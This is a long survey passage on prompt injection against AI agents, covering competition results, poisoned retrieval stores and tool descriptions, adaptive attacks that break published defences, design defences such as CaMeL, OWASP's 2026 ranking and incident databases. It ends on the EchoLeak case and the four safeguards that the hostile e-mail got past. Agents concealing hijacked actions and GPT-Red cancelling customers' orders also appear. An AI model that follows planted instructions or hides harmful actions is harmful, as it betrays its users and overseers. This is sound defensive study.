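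The test of origins is stricter than an attacker needs, because a text can lose its watermark and still keep its original subject and argument. The removal rates are better evidence, and they show that this general attack is unreliable on text. They don't show that image watermarks are safe, because MarkNull uses a more direct method than random changes.

The proof also lets the attacker finish with a different answer of equal quality. This is enough for a student who needs any good essay. Someone making a fake video of a particular politician must keep the face, the voice and the message, which leaves fewer acceptable versions and may slow the attack. But they can also choose a generator that adds no watermark. Platforms can use watermarks to label the large amount of generated material that nobody has tried to disguise, but they shouldn't treat a picture without one as real.

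## Experiments with systems that retrieve, browse and act

Connecting a model to a mailbox, the web or an outside tool adds sources of untrusted content, and usually sinks as well. To measure how much danger each connection adds, researchers would ideally keep the model and the attack the same and add one connection at a time. The experiments that test one model in several settings come closest to this.

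### The first indirect injections

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit two early papers with separating direct from indirect prompt injection. In one of them, *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in content that an assistant would later read, such as a web page, and showed that Bing's chat feature could follow them. The attacker never had to contact the assistant or its user. These demonstrations proved that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked.

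Later researchers built injections that spread from one assistant to another. McHugh and colleagues describe Morris-II, a worm that Cohen and colleagues built to attack e-mail assistants with a retrieval store. A hostile message enters the store, and when the assistant retrieves it while answering another e-mail, the model copies the instruction into its reply. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the cycle repeats without anyone clicking a link. The worm can spread only through assistants that both read and send mail, so one that could not send mail would stop it at the first mailbox.

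### Poisoned stores, memories and tool descriptions

An instruction in a retrieval store does nothing until the search returns it and the model follows it. For a given question,

chance of a successful attack = r × f,

where r is the chance that the search returns the hostile passage and f is the chance that the model follows it once it is in the prompt. Suppose a hostile page in a shop's store comes up for 2% of questions and the model follows it 5% of the time. The attack then works on one question in 1,000, or ten times a day for a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions.

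The attacker can raise r by writing the page around a common question, because the search favours passages that resemble the question. A large store gives little protection, since the system passes on only the few best matches and a million harmless pages on other subjects won't displace the malicious one. Who can write to the store matters more than its size. A store of the shop's own manuals is a much smaller risk than one that also holds customers' e-mails, even if the same model searches both.

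A hostile page can plant an instruction in an agent's memory that carries over into a later session, whose log won't include the page. A test limited to one session would record such an attack as unsuccessful. To detect it, the tester has to plant the instruction in one session, open a new session without the page, and measure what the agent does there.

Tool descriptions reach the model before it has read any e-mail or web page. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting a model to outside services. Zhang and colleagues put the number of public MCP servers at more than 10,000. Ox Security, which sells security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt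 injection or poisoned tool descriptions, as did 26% of the flagged agent skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load). These are shares of the flagged components, not of all MCP servers and skills, and they don't measure how often a model would follow the descriptions.

Ox Security also reported that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed, so a team that only checks updates for suspicious changes would miss most of them. Two-thirds ran on the publisher's own computers, where a customer can't verify which code is running. The team can still lock the description text that the model receives and review it by hand, but this won't control what the tool returns.

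### A competition with 464 attackers

Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks through a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as a shop or home controls, 15 involved a software project, and 8 involved a screen that the agent operated with mouse and keyboard.

In each scenario, the attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent e-mails, and the attacker wrote the body of a marketing e-mail in the same inbox. The attack succeeded if the assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Most scenarios also required the final reply to conceal the attack, because many users read only that reply.

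The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the attacker could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the concealment requirement lowers the rates. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts led to the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check, which gives the 8.5%. The success rate for a thief who doesn't mind the victim noticing a payment afterwards would be closer to 16%.

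Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time with tools, 3.13% on screens and 2.51% in software projects. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable on screens than with tools (16.2% compared with 8.9%), as was Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% compared with 0.6%). The average for screens excludes three models that couldn't process images.

The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attack that beats a robust model therefore works widely, and testing a strong model only with attacks developed on a weak one reveals little about its defences. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

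### One model with different connections

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show fairly directly how connecting a model to outside content affects its security. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat but 3.77% of attacks in content that an agent was processing, roughly 75 times the rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives lower failure rates for the successor model, 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones, which narrows the gap to about twentyfold.

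In July 2026, Anthropic published results for three kinds of connection in the Claude Opus 5 system card. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards when each model could reason before acting.

| Model | Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Operating a screen (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Browsing (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
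| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 failed almost a third of the time in a browser, although its coding results alone would have placed it among the safest models available. Browsing isn't always the worst setting, since Sonnet 5 did better there than on a screen. The columns differ in the source of the attacks as well as the connection. An automated attacker produced the coding and screen attacks, while professional testers wrote the browser attacks. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models and did not adapt to the new ones, which probably makes all four coding figures look better than they should.

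Even within one agent, an injection's success rate depends on its entry point. In *LivePI* (2026), injections in a group chat succeeded on every model tested, while those in e-mail succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time. Injections in shared text snippets failed on four models and succeeded 20% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that the group chat result is at least partly due to how the agent handles chat messages. For example, an agent may treat everyone in a group chat as its user, which a developer can fix without changing the model.

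A newer or larger model won't necessarily resist attacks better. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate fell from 26.3% on GPT-5 to 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4, but it was lowest on the smallest model, GPT-5-Nano, at 8.4%.

Rankings can also reverse between tests. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, the GPT-5.6 variant Luna failed less often than Sol (2.94% compared with 3.77%). When Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the public competition, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time on Luna and 20.0% on Sol. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate in that comparison, at 2.0%. Anthropic has an interest in that result, though outside organisations helped to build the test.

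### What a hundred attempts add up to

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time may sound unimportant. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of failing every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

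Real attempts aren't independent, and comparing the formula with published results shows how far off it is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* gives rates from the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen. The last two rows come from Anthropic's test with 1,130 attacks.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
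|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates every time because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Claude Opus 5 is an extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts to hijack it through a screen succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. Independent attempts at the same average rate would have produced at least one success in about nine scenarios.

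An average attack success rate of 1% can describe very different systems. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in every scenario, 100 independent attempts on any one scenario give a 63% chance of at least one success. If attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario give only a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who finds the weak scenario succeeds on the first try. A team needs the rate for each scenario as well as the average.

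Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Detection can lower their success rate, since a shop may block a sender after the fifth strange e-mail. An attacker can also target many people at once instead of repeating an attack on one person. If 100,000 agents read a hostile web page with a 1% success rate, it would hijack 1,000 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

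### Pictures on an agent's screen

The screen scenarios in the public competition put written instructions in sidebars and advertisements, which then appeared in the agent's screenshots.

In *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, Aichberger and colleagues (2025) altered part of the screen, such as the desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, so that the agent's model would output a harmful command. The alteration was an adversarial perturbation, a computed change to the image rather than readable words. Computing it requires the parameters of the model or a closely related one, so a team using a closed model can again test written instructions first.

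Safeguards also seem to be weaker on screens. Anthropic uses probes to inspect what tools return and flag likely injections before the model acts. The probes cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding (from 7.03% to 2.09% of attempts), but by only about 28% on a screen (from 7.14% to 5.11%). Sonnet 5 showed a similar difference. This may be because a screenshot mixes the attacker's words with everything else on the page, but the two tests also used different attacks.

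### Training and detectors under adaptive attack

One defence is to train the model on injections until it ignores them. Another is to put a detector in front of the model, usually a smaller model that classifies each e-mail or page as safe or hostile. Both can appear very effective when tested against a fixed list of known attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests Willison discussed, in which attackers adapted to each of 12 published defences. In each round of the automated attacks, a program proposes injections, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best injections to write the next batch. The table covers the defences tested on agents or with prompt injections in outside content.

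| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special characters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify content before or after the model processes it | Above 90% |
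| PIGuard | Classifies content in the same way | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had achieved success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously hostile. Some presented the attacker's goal as a company rule or a necessary first step, and a detector that flagged every such sentence would also block ordinary business e-mail.

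The automated attacker had advantages that an outsider may lack, including the detector's confidence score after each try. But the more than 500 human competitors had less feedback and still collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. An attacker can also test attacks on their own account before targeting a victim.

Developers have since changed how they test. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues as its reason for distrusting fixed lists of attacks. OpenAI built GPT-Red, an automated attacker that improves by playing against models that learn to block it. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. This seems to reverse the advantage humans had over automated attackers, although people in the competition divided their time among 13 models. The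 Decoder reports that GPT-Red also manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to measure their robustness, so the 0.21% failure rate for GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of robustness to attacks like GPT-Red's than to others. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) shows why this matters. Researchers attacked the small model Qwen3-4B with two automated tools, then retrained one copy on the first tool's 7,132 successful attacks and another on the second tool's 4,282. New attacks on 40 difficult tasks hijacked up to 19 for the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 for the other.

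The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks are too few to be conclusive, though the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

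### What detectors cost the user

A detector that discards a suspicious e-mail also discards any information in it that the agent needs. In the PIPETTE experiment, PromptGuard blocked one attack slightly more often than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. In tests without an attack, PIPETTE's training did not reduce task completion. The trained version finished 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original.

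False alarms cause a similar loss when nobody is attacking. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests detectors on 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection, and reports substantial false-positive rates even among leading models. False alarms add up over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless pages, an agent that opens 50 harmless pages has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

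Better detectors can still make attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic reported that its original safeguards for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. In July 2026, it tested a system that combines probes on incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both in place, none of the browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

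The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The headline overcredits the model, because 3.70% of attack attempts succeeded without the safeguards. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios (at 95% confidence), and each scenario allowed only ten attempts.

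### Approval and narrower permissions

If some injections will always succeed, designers can still limit their effects. They can require a person to approve each sensitive action, but the study of paid developers found that people often approve dangerous commands. Approval is even less reliable when the model writes the description that the user sees, because an injection can make it describe a payment to a thief as a routine invoice. Ordinary software should therefore fill in the approval window from the tool call, showing the actual recipient and amount.

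Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that summarises mail doesn't need to send it, and removing that permission removes one element of the lethal trifecta. This stops working when a harmful action needs the same permission as the task. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's real job, such as marking an important e-mail as read, which an assistant that sorts mail needs permission to do. A narrower rule might still work, such as one that lets the assistant mark newsletters as read but not messages from the user's contacts.

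### Separation by design

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, move the decision about what to do away from any model that has processed untrusted content. Suppose a user types, "Send the total on the latest supplier invoice to accounts." Their system, CaMeL, handles the request in stages:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and e-mails it to accounts.
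2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step requires reading the invoice, a second model without tools extracts the total and returns it as a value.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before any tool call.

A hostile sentence in the invoice can make the second model return the wrong total, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient. The interpreter enforces these limits, so the protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

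McHugh and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of everyday agent tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some information may still leak indirectly, for example through whether a later step runs. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, but none of them works like CaMeL, so their results neither count against it nor confirm that it works. Five researchers worked on both papers.

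Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described several related designs in June 2025. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this kind of architecture because attacks transfer widely between models. In the strictest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. That suits a telephone menu but not an assistant that has to summarise what it finds. Another design gives each document to a separate copy of the model and accepts only a limited answer, such as a score from one to ten. A CV containing malicious instructions could then raise its own score but not lower the scores of other CVs.

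### Separation for images and sound

AgentDojo consists of text tasks, so CaMeL's result doesn't show how well the defence works on pictures or speech, but the principle should apply to attached files too. If the invoice is a photo, the second model can read it and return the total, which the interpreter treats as untrusted, as it would for text. Instructions hidden by resizing or computed noise still can't add a step. However, a perturbation that makes the model read £900 as £9,000 would change the payment, because the amount is data and the plan already includes sending whatever amount the model returns.

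Planning is harder to separate from untrusted input when an agent operates a screen. The planner can't write the full program in advance if the next click depends on where a button appears or which window has just opened. If it uses a screenshot to decide its next step, the untrusted image helps determine the plan. A designer can fix the plan at a higher level, such as "open the booking site, choose the cheapest train, stop before payment", and have software enforce the list of allowed sites and the stop before payment. A hostile advertisement could still make the agent choose the wrong train within those limits.

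CaMeL depends on the planner receiving only the user's words, but a voice assistant's microphone also picks up the television, so the trusted request may include words that aren't the user's. If the planner processes the audio directly, an attacker's speech in the background can reach the one part of the system that the design was meant to protect. Having the user confirm a transcript before planning begins would fix this, provided the planner then receives only the transcript. The assistant would lose the user's tone of voice and some speed, and it would need a screen or another way to confirm the words.

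## Records of attacks and faults in deployed systems

Laboratory experiments measure how often an attack works once launched. To judge how likely an attack is, a team also needs to know how often attackers try it on real products and how often harm follows.

### How OWASP ranked ten risks

OWASP based earlier editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications entirely on practitioners' votes, but it also used incident records for the edition released on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automatic classifiers to assign a category, so the other 1,075 (14%) couldn't affect the ranking.

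The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but they wanted the data to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote. The table shows the result, with descriptions drawing on accounts by Respan and SC Media.

| Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Category | What it covers |
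|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data in replies, logs, tool calls or other unauthorised channels |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, training data or add-ons from outside |
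| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Malicious data in training, fine-tuning or retrieval |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that exhaust computing power or money |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong output that seems credible enough to act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions or internal policies |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the similarity search that selects passages for the model |
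| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Software that uses model output without checking it |

The codes changed along with the rankings. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption, so Respan advises teams to record which edition a finding refers to.

Improper output handling fell five places, but Invicti notes that its scope grew to include renderers that fetch links automatically, so the lower rank doesn't mean that the risk has shrunk. Unbounded consumption rose furthest, by four places. Eilon Cohen of the firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that limiting the number of chat messages is no longer enough, because one request to an agent can start dozens or hundreds of operations. Invicti lists multimodal requests among the factors that raise the cost of a single input.

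### Where the votes and the incidents disagree

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on raw incident counts. The gap was widest for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident data.

The 75/25 weighting doesn't fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data would score

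0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

The vote and the data agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it ranked second in both, its combined rank would be 2 and it would take first place. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, so a large lead in the vote could outweigh a poor result in the data. Under either method, prompt injection came first because of the vote.

AI systems can produce misinformation without an attacker. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. Invicti suggests that voters were thinking of older products, in which a wrong answer stayed in the chat window. Security specialists may also see wrong answers as another department's problem. The incident data is a good reason to add such failures to a threat model, but it measures frequency better than severity, because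 an incident that wastes three hours and one that empties a bank account can each produce one record.

Excessive agency rose in the ranking because both the vote and the data supported moving it up. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, argues that businesses can use this agreement to decide where to start. The agreement is stronger support than a vote alone, although voters had probably heard about some of the incidents in the data.

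The project leaders advise readers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to use the surrounding system to limit the damage. They believe they now have evidence for this advice, according to ReversingLabs. The evidence is indirect, because a count of incidents doesn't compare systems that have narrow permissions with similar systems that don't. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects that an agent behaves differently on every run, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. But a spending limit works even if nobody can predict what the agent will do, and quick detection comes too late for an irreversible payment.

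### A wider definition of prompt injection

OWASP's 2026 definition of prompt injection covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. Respan explains that the input needn't come from the user, be readable by people or appear on the screen. It may arrive in a tool's response or the model's intermediate reasoning.

This definition covers more than input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that the input can come from a legitimate user, so the definition includes accidents. It also seems to include jailbreaks and the computed noise in AudioHijack, which contains no spoken instruction. An altered photo of a panda that a model describes as a dog is harder to classify, because the input changed the model's behaviour but the result is a wrong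 answer, which OWASP lists under misinformation.

OWASP put attacks that hide instructions in images and sound under prompt injection instead of giving them their own category, to avoid fragmenting the list with thin new categories. That is sensible for a list of ten, but an analyst who finds "prompt injection" in an incident summary can't tell whether the attacker used an e-mail, a photo or a voice message.

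### Why the records contain so few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to defenders. Infosecurity Magazine quotes its report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". To compare this with other explanations, it helps to write the expected number of recorded injections as a product:

records = E × h × f × d × c.

E is the number of items that AI systems read, h is the share that contain an injection, and f is the chance that the model follows the injection and does harm. The last two factors are d, the chance that someone notices the harm and reports it publicly, and c, the chance that the report is classified as prompt injection.

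Suppose AI systems read a billion items, one in 100,000 contains an injection, and 1% of those injections succeed, giving 100 successful attacks. If people report 10% of them and the classifier sorts 80% of the reports correctly, the database gains eight records. Defences that cut the success rate tenfold would reduce that to about one record, but so would a tenfold drop in reporting, so we can't tell from the count alone which factor is small.

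Defences probably explain part of the low count. Some companies have reduced f considerably, and a team that removes an agent's permission to send mail also prevents some of the harm. But Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences in 2025, and Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If that is right, better models are unlikely to be the main reason for the low count. Invicti calls instructions hidden in images and sound "mostly undefended", so defences can hardly explain the low count of those incidents.

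Under-reporting is at least as plausible. Customers can often recognise a wrong answer, but an agent compromised by prompt injection may conceal what it did. In the public competition, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions also passed the test for concealment. A company that discovers an injection may fix it privately to protect its reputation or its customers.

The choice of databases also affects which problems are recorded. A vulnerability database is better suited to a fault in a particular version of a program, which a supplier can name and repair, than to a general weakness of language models. One entry may describe a fault that nobody exploited or one that affected thousands of customers. A database of AI harms is more likely to include a chatbot's false statement, because the public can see it. Combining the two could therefore produce more records of misinformation than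 of injection, even if injection caused as much harm.

Classification could lower the count further. If a hidden instruction makes an agent forward private mail, the cause is prompt injection, the result is information disclosure, and the agent's unnecessary permission to send mail is excessive agency, which OWASP defines regardless of what made the model misbehave. If each record gets only one label, the classifier may record the result instead of the cause, because the result is usually easier to identify. Injection may be especially hard to identify in records with too little detail, because proving it often requires the prompt and the logs.

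Finally, criminals may have had few worthwhile targets. Hijacking an assistant that only answers product questions earns an attacker very little, and attackers can still use ordinary phishing. If so, the low count is a poor guide to the future, because each assistant that gains access to email or payments becomes a better target.

| Explanation | Factor it lowers | Observation that would support it |
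|---|---|---|
| Defences work | f | Company logs show many attempts and few successes |
| Victims don't notice or report attacks | d | Private investigations find many more cases than public databases |
| Databases favour other faults | d | Injections are more common in records collected for that purpose |
| Classifiers choose another category | c | Experts who reread the records find injections under other labels |
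| Attackers have few profitable targets | h | Logs show few attempts, mostly against systems with valuable permissions |

Wilson's statement and the lack of defences for images and sound are evidence against defences being the main reason for the low count of injection attacks. Concealment and overlapping categories are well-established problems, but nobody can estimate their size from the totals. A team should therefore not treat the low count as evidence that injection is rare.

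### What a database counts as an incident

Such totals depend heavily on the rules for inclusion. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public collection, has 7,725 entries, about as many as OWASP's corpus, but the two may not contain the same records. Its definition of an incident covers any real misuse, published vulnerability, credible research demonstration or sufficiently detailed red-team finding. It also includes one entry for each type of test in garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning language models. These entries describe ways to attack a model and may not involve a victim.

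Users can partly correct for this because the collection labels each entry by type, such as real-world, research or red-team, and marks how thoroughly it has been checked. Anyone who quotes the total without using these labels will overstate the number of real attacks.

Duplicates are another difficulty. The collection merges entries that share a vulnerability number, a source number or a web address, or that have similar titles from about the same time. It may still keep two newspaper reports of one attack as separate entries if their headlines differ, or merge two different attacks that have similar headlines.

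Its mappings also use the 2025 edition of OWASP's list, so anyone comparing them with the 2026 ranking has to translate the codes first.

MIT runs an incident tracker that uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from the public and experts. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that some classification errors probably remain, though the classifier agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. These results suggest that a disagreement between two classifications isn't necessarily a software fault, since experts may disagree about the same case. They don't measure the accuracy of OWASP's classifiers.

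### Missing information about modality and connections

Entries in *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* have fields for the attack method, affected product, severity and possible fixes, but none for modality. An analyst can search the descriptions for "image" or "audio", but many reports won't specify whether the system converted speech to text or passed the audio directly to the model.

Information about connections is somewhat better. Entries can include codes from OWASP's agentic list, tags such as "mcp" and MAESTRO layers, which can identify a fault in an agent's tools. None of these fully records the integration pattern, so a chatbot with a retrieval store and an assistant inside an office suite could receive the same codes.

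Comparing risks requires figures for how often each type of input is used, as well as accurate labels. Suppose a database contained 500 injections through text and 50 through photos. If people used text 100 times as often as photos, the rate of recorded injections per use would be ten times as high for photos.

A more useful incident form would record the kind of file or signal that carried the attack, whether the system converted it, which data and tools the model could reach, and where the harm occurred. Most of this is already on a good data flow diagram, so the team could copy it into the report.

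### Microsoft's tests of its own products

Red-team reports can describe an attack's whole route in more detail, because the testers know exactly what they did. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses. The operations covered individual models, applications, plug-ins and assistants. They all came from Microsoft's own work, so they aren't a random sample of the industry.

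The researchers describe each finding by its system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. The table shows two of their cases in this form.

| Part | A model that accepts pictures | A video-processing application |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that takes images and text | An application that combines video processing with generative AI |
| Actor | A hostile user | A hostile user |
| Technique | Put the forbidden request on the picture as text | Upload a specially prepared file |
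| Weakness | Too little safety training on pictures | An outdated video library |
| Impact | The model produces material it should refuse | The server makes requests that the attacker chooses |

The video case doesn't depend on the model, so a team that tested only whether the model followed instructions in videos would miss it. An ordinary check for outdated software could find it. The scheme also allows for an actor without hostile intentions, so it can describe a person who receives dangerous advice from a chatbot during a crisis.

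Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to compute gradients to break an AI system, because simple techniques often work, especially when the attacker combines weaknesses in several parts of a product. This agrees with the image experiments. But testers with a deadline have good reason to try simple attacks first and stop when one succeeds, so their record can't show how often a gradient-based attack would also have worked.

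A successful red-team operation proves that people could exploit a weakness, but not how many criminals know about it or would bother to use it. The testers may also have had documents or accounts that an outsider would lack.

### From laboratory success to real incidents

Nearly every relevant item in a laboratory test of indirect injection contains an attack, whereas most pages and e-mails in ordinary use do not. This difference alone can explain why success rates are high in tests but few incidents are recorded.

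Suppose an agent reads 1,000 web pages a month and one page in 100,000 contains an injection aimed at it. If the agent follows 8.5% of them, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the public competition, the expected number of successful attacks is

1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.085 = 0.00085 a month.

Each user would have about a one-in-1,200 chance of suffering a successful attack that month, which amounts to about 850 successful attacks among a million users. An individual could reasonably consider the risk small, but the provider would need to treat successful attacks as regular events.

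The least certain number in this calculation is the share of hostile pages. A scan of public pages can estimate it, but the scan should weight each page by how often agents read it, so that an abandoned blog does not count as much as a popular shop. It would also need to separate real attacks from jokes, security demonstrations and articles that quote an injection.

Scans can also miss attacks. A scanner that resembled an ordinary browser would have received the harmless version of the page that targeted Claude's software. A scanner that reads only a page's text would miss instructions in pictures, sound or video. Even when a scan finds instructions, establishing whether any agent followed them requires the agent's logs or evidence from a victim.

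Ox Security's figure for suspicious MCP servers can't be used as the value of h for a typical collection of tools, because a team that installs only a few reviewed servers may have much lower exposure.

Public scans also leave out private mail, shared documents and meeting recordings, which are the main sources for many office assistants. Providers of these assistants can collect better evidence by recording suspected injections and the number of items the assistant read. If they also record the modality, the source and the tool call that followed, they can calculate separate rates for photos and e-mails and count the attempts that a permission limit stopped. These logs need strict access controls because they may contain the private messages the attacker wanted.

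## Case reports from deployed products

A case report can follow an attack from the first e-mail or photo to the harm, unlike most database entries. Of the four main cases here, three are researchers' demonstrations on live products and one is real abuse with many victims. The companies haven't published their threat models for these products, so the failed assumption in each case is an inference from the design and the attack.

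### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside an office suite. When an employee asks a question, it searches material the employee can open, including e-mails, Teams chats and shared files, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Only people inside the organisation can use it.

Outsiders could still influence Copilot, because anyone can send an employee an e-mail. Researchers at Aim Security discovered this in January 2025, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives their first-hand report. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attacker as someone with no account and no access to Copilot. The victim only has to ask Copilot an ordinary work question from time to time.

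The e-mail had to get past four obstacles:

1. *The injection classifier.* Microsoft screened incoming text for hostile instructions. The researchers wrote theirs as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier didn't flag them.
2. *The search.* Copilot had to retrieve the e-mail. The researchers made it long and covered many workplace topics, so that some passage would match whatever the employee asked.
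3. *The link filter.* The instructions made the model put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address. Microsoft removed outside links from replies, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. An image address written in this way needed no click, because the browser would try to fetch the picture automatically.
4. *The list of approved sites.* The browser could load images only from certain sites. One of them was a Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so it carried the data to the attacker's server.

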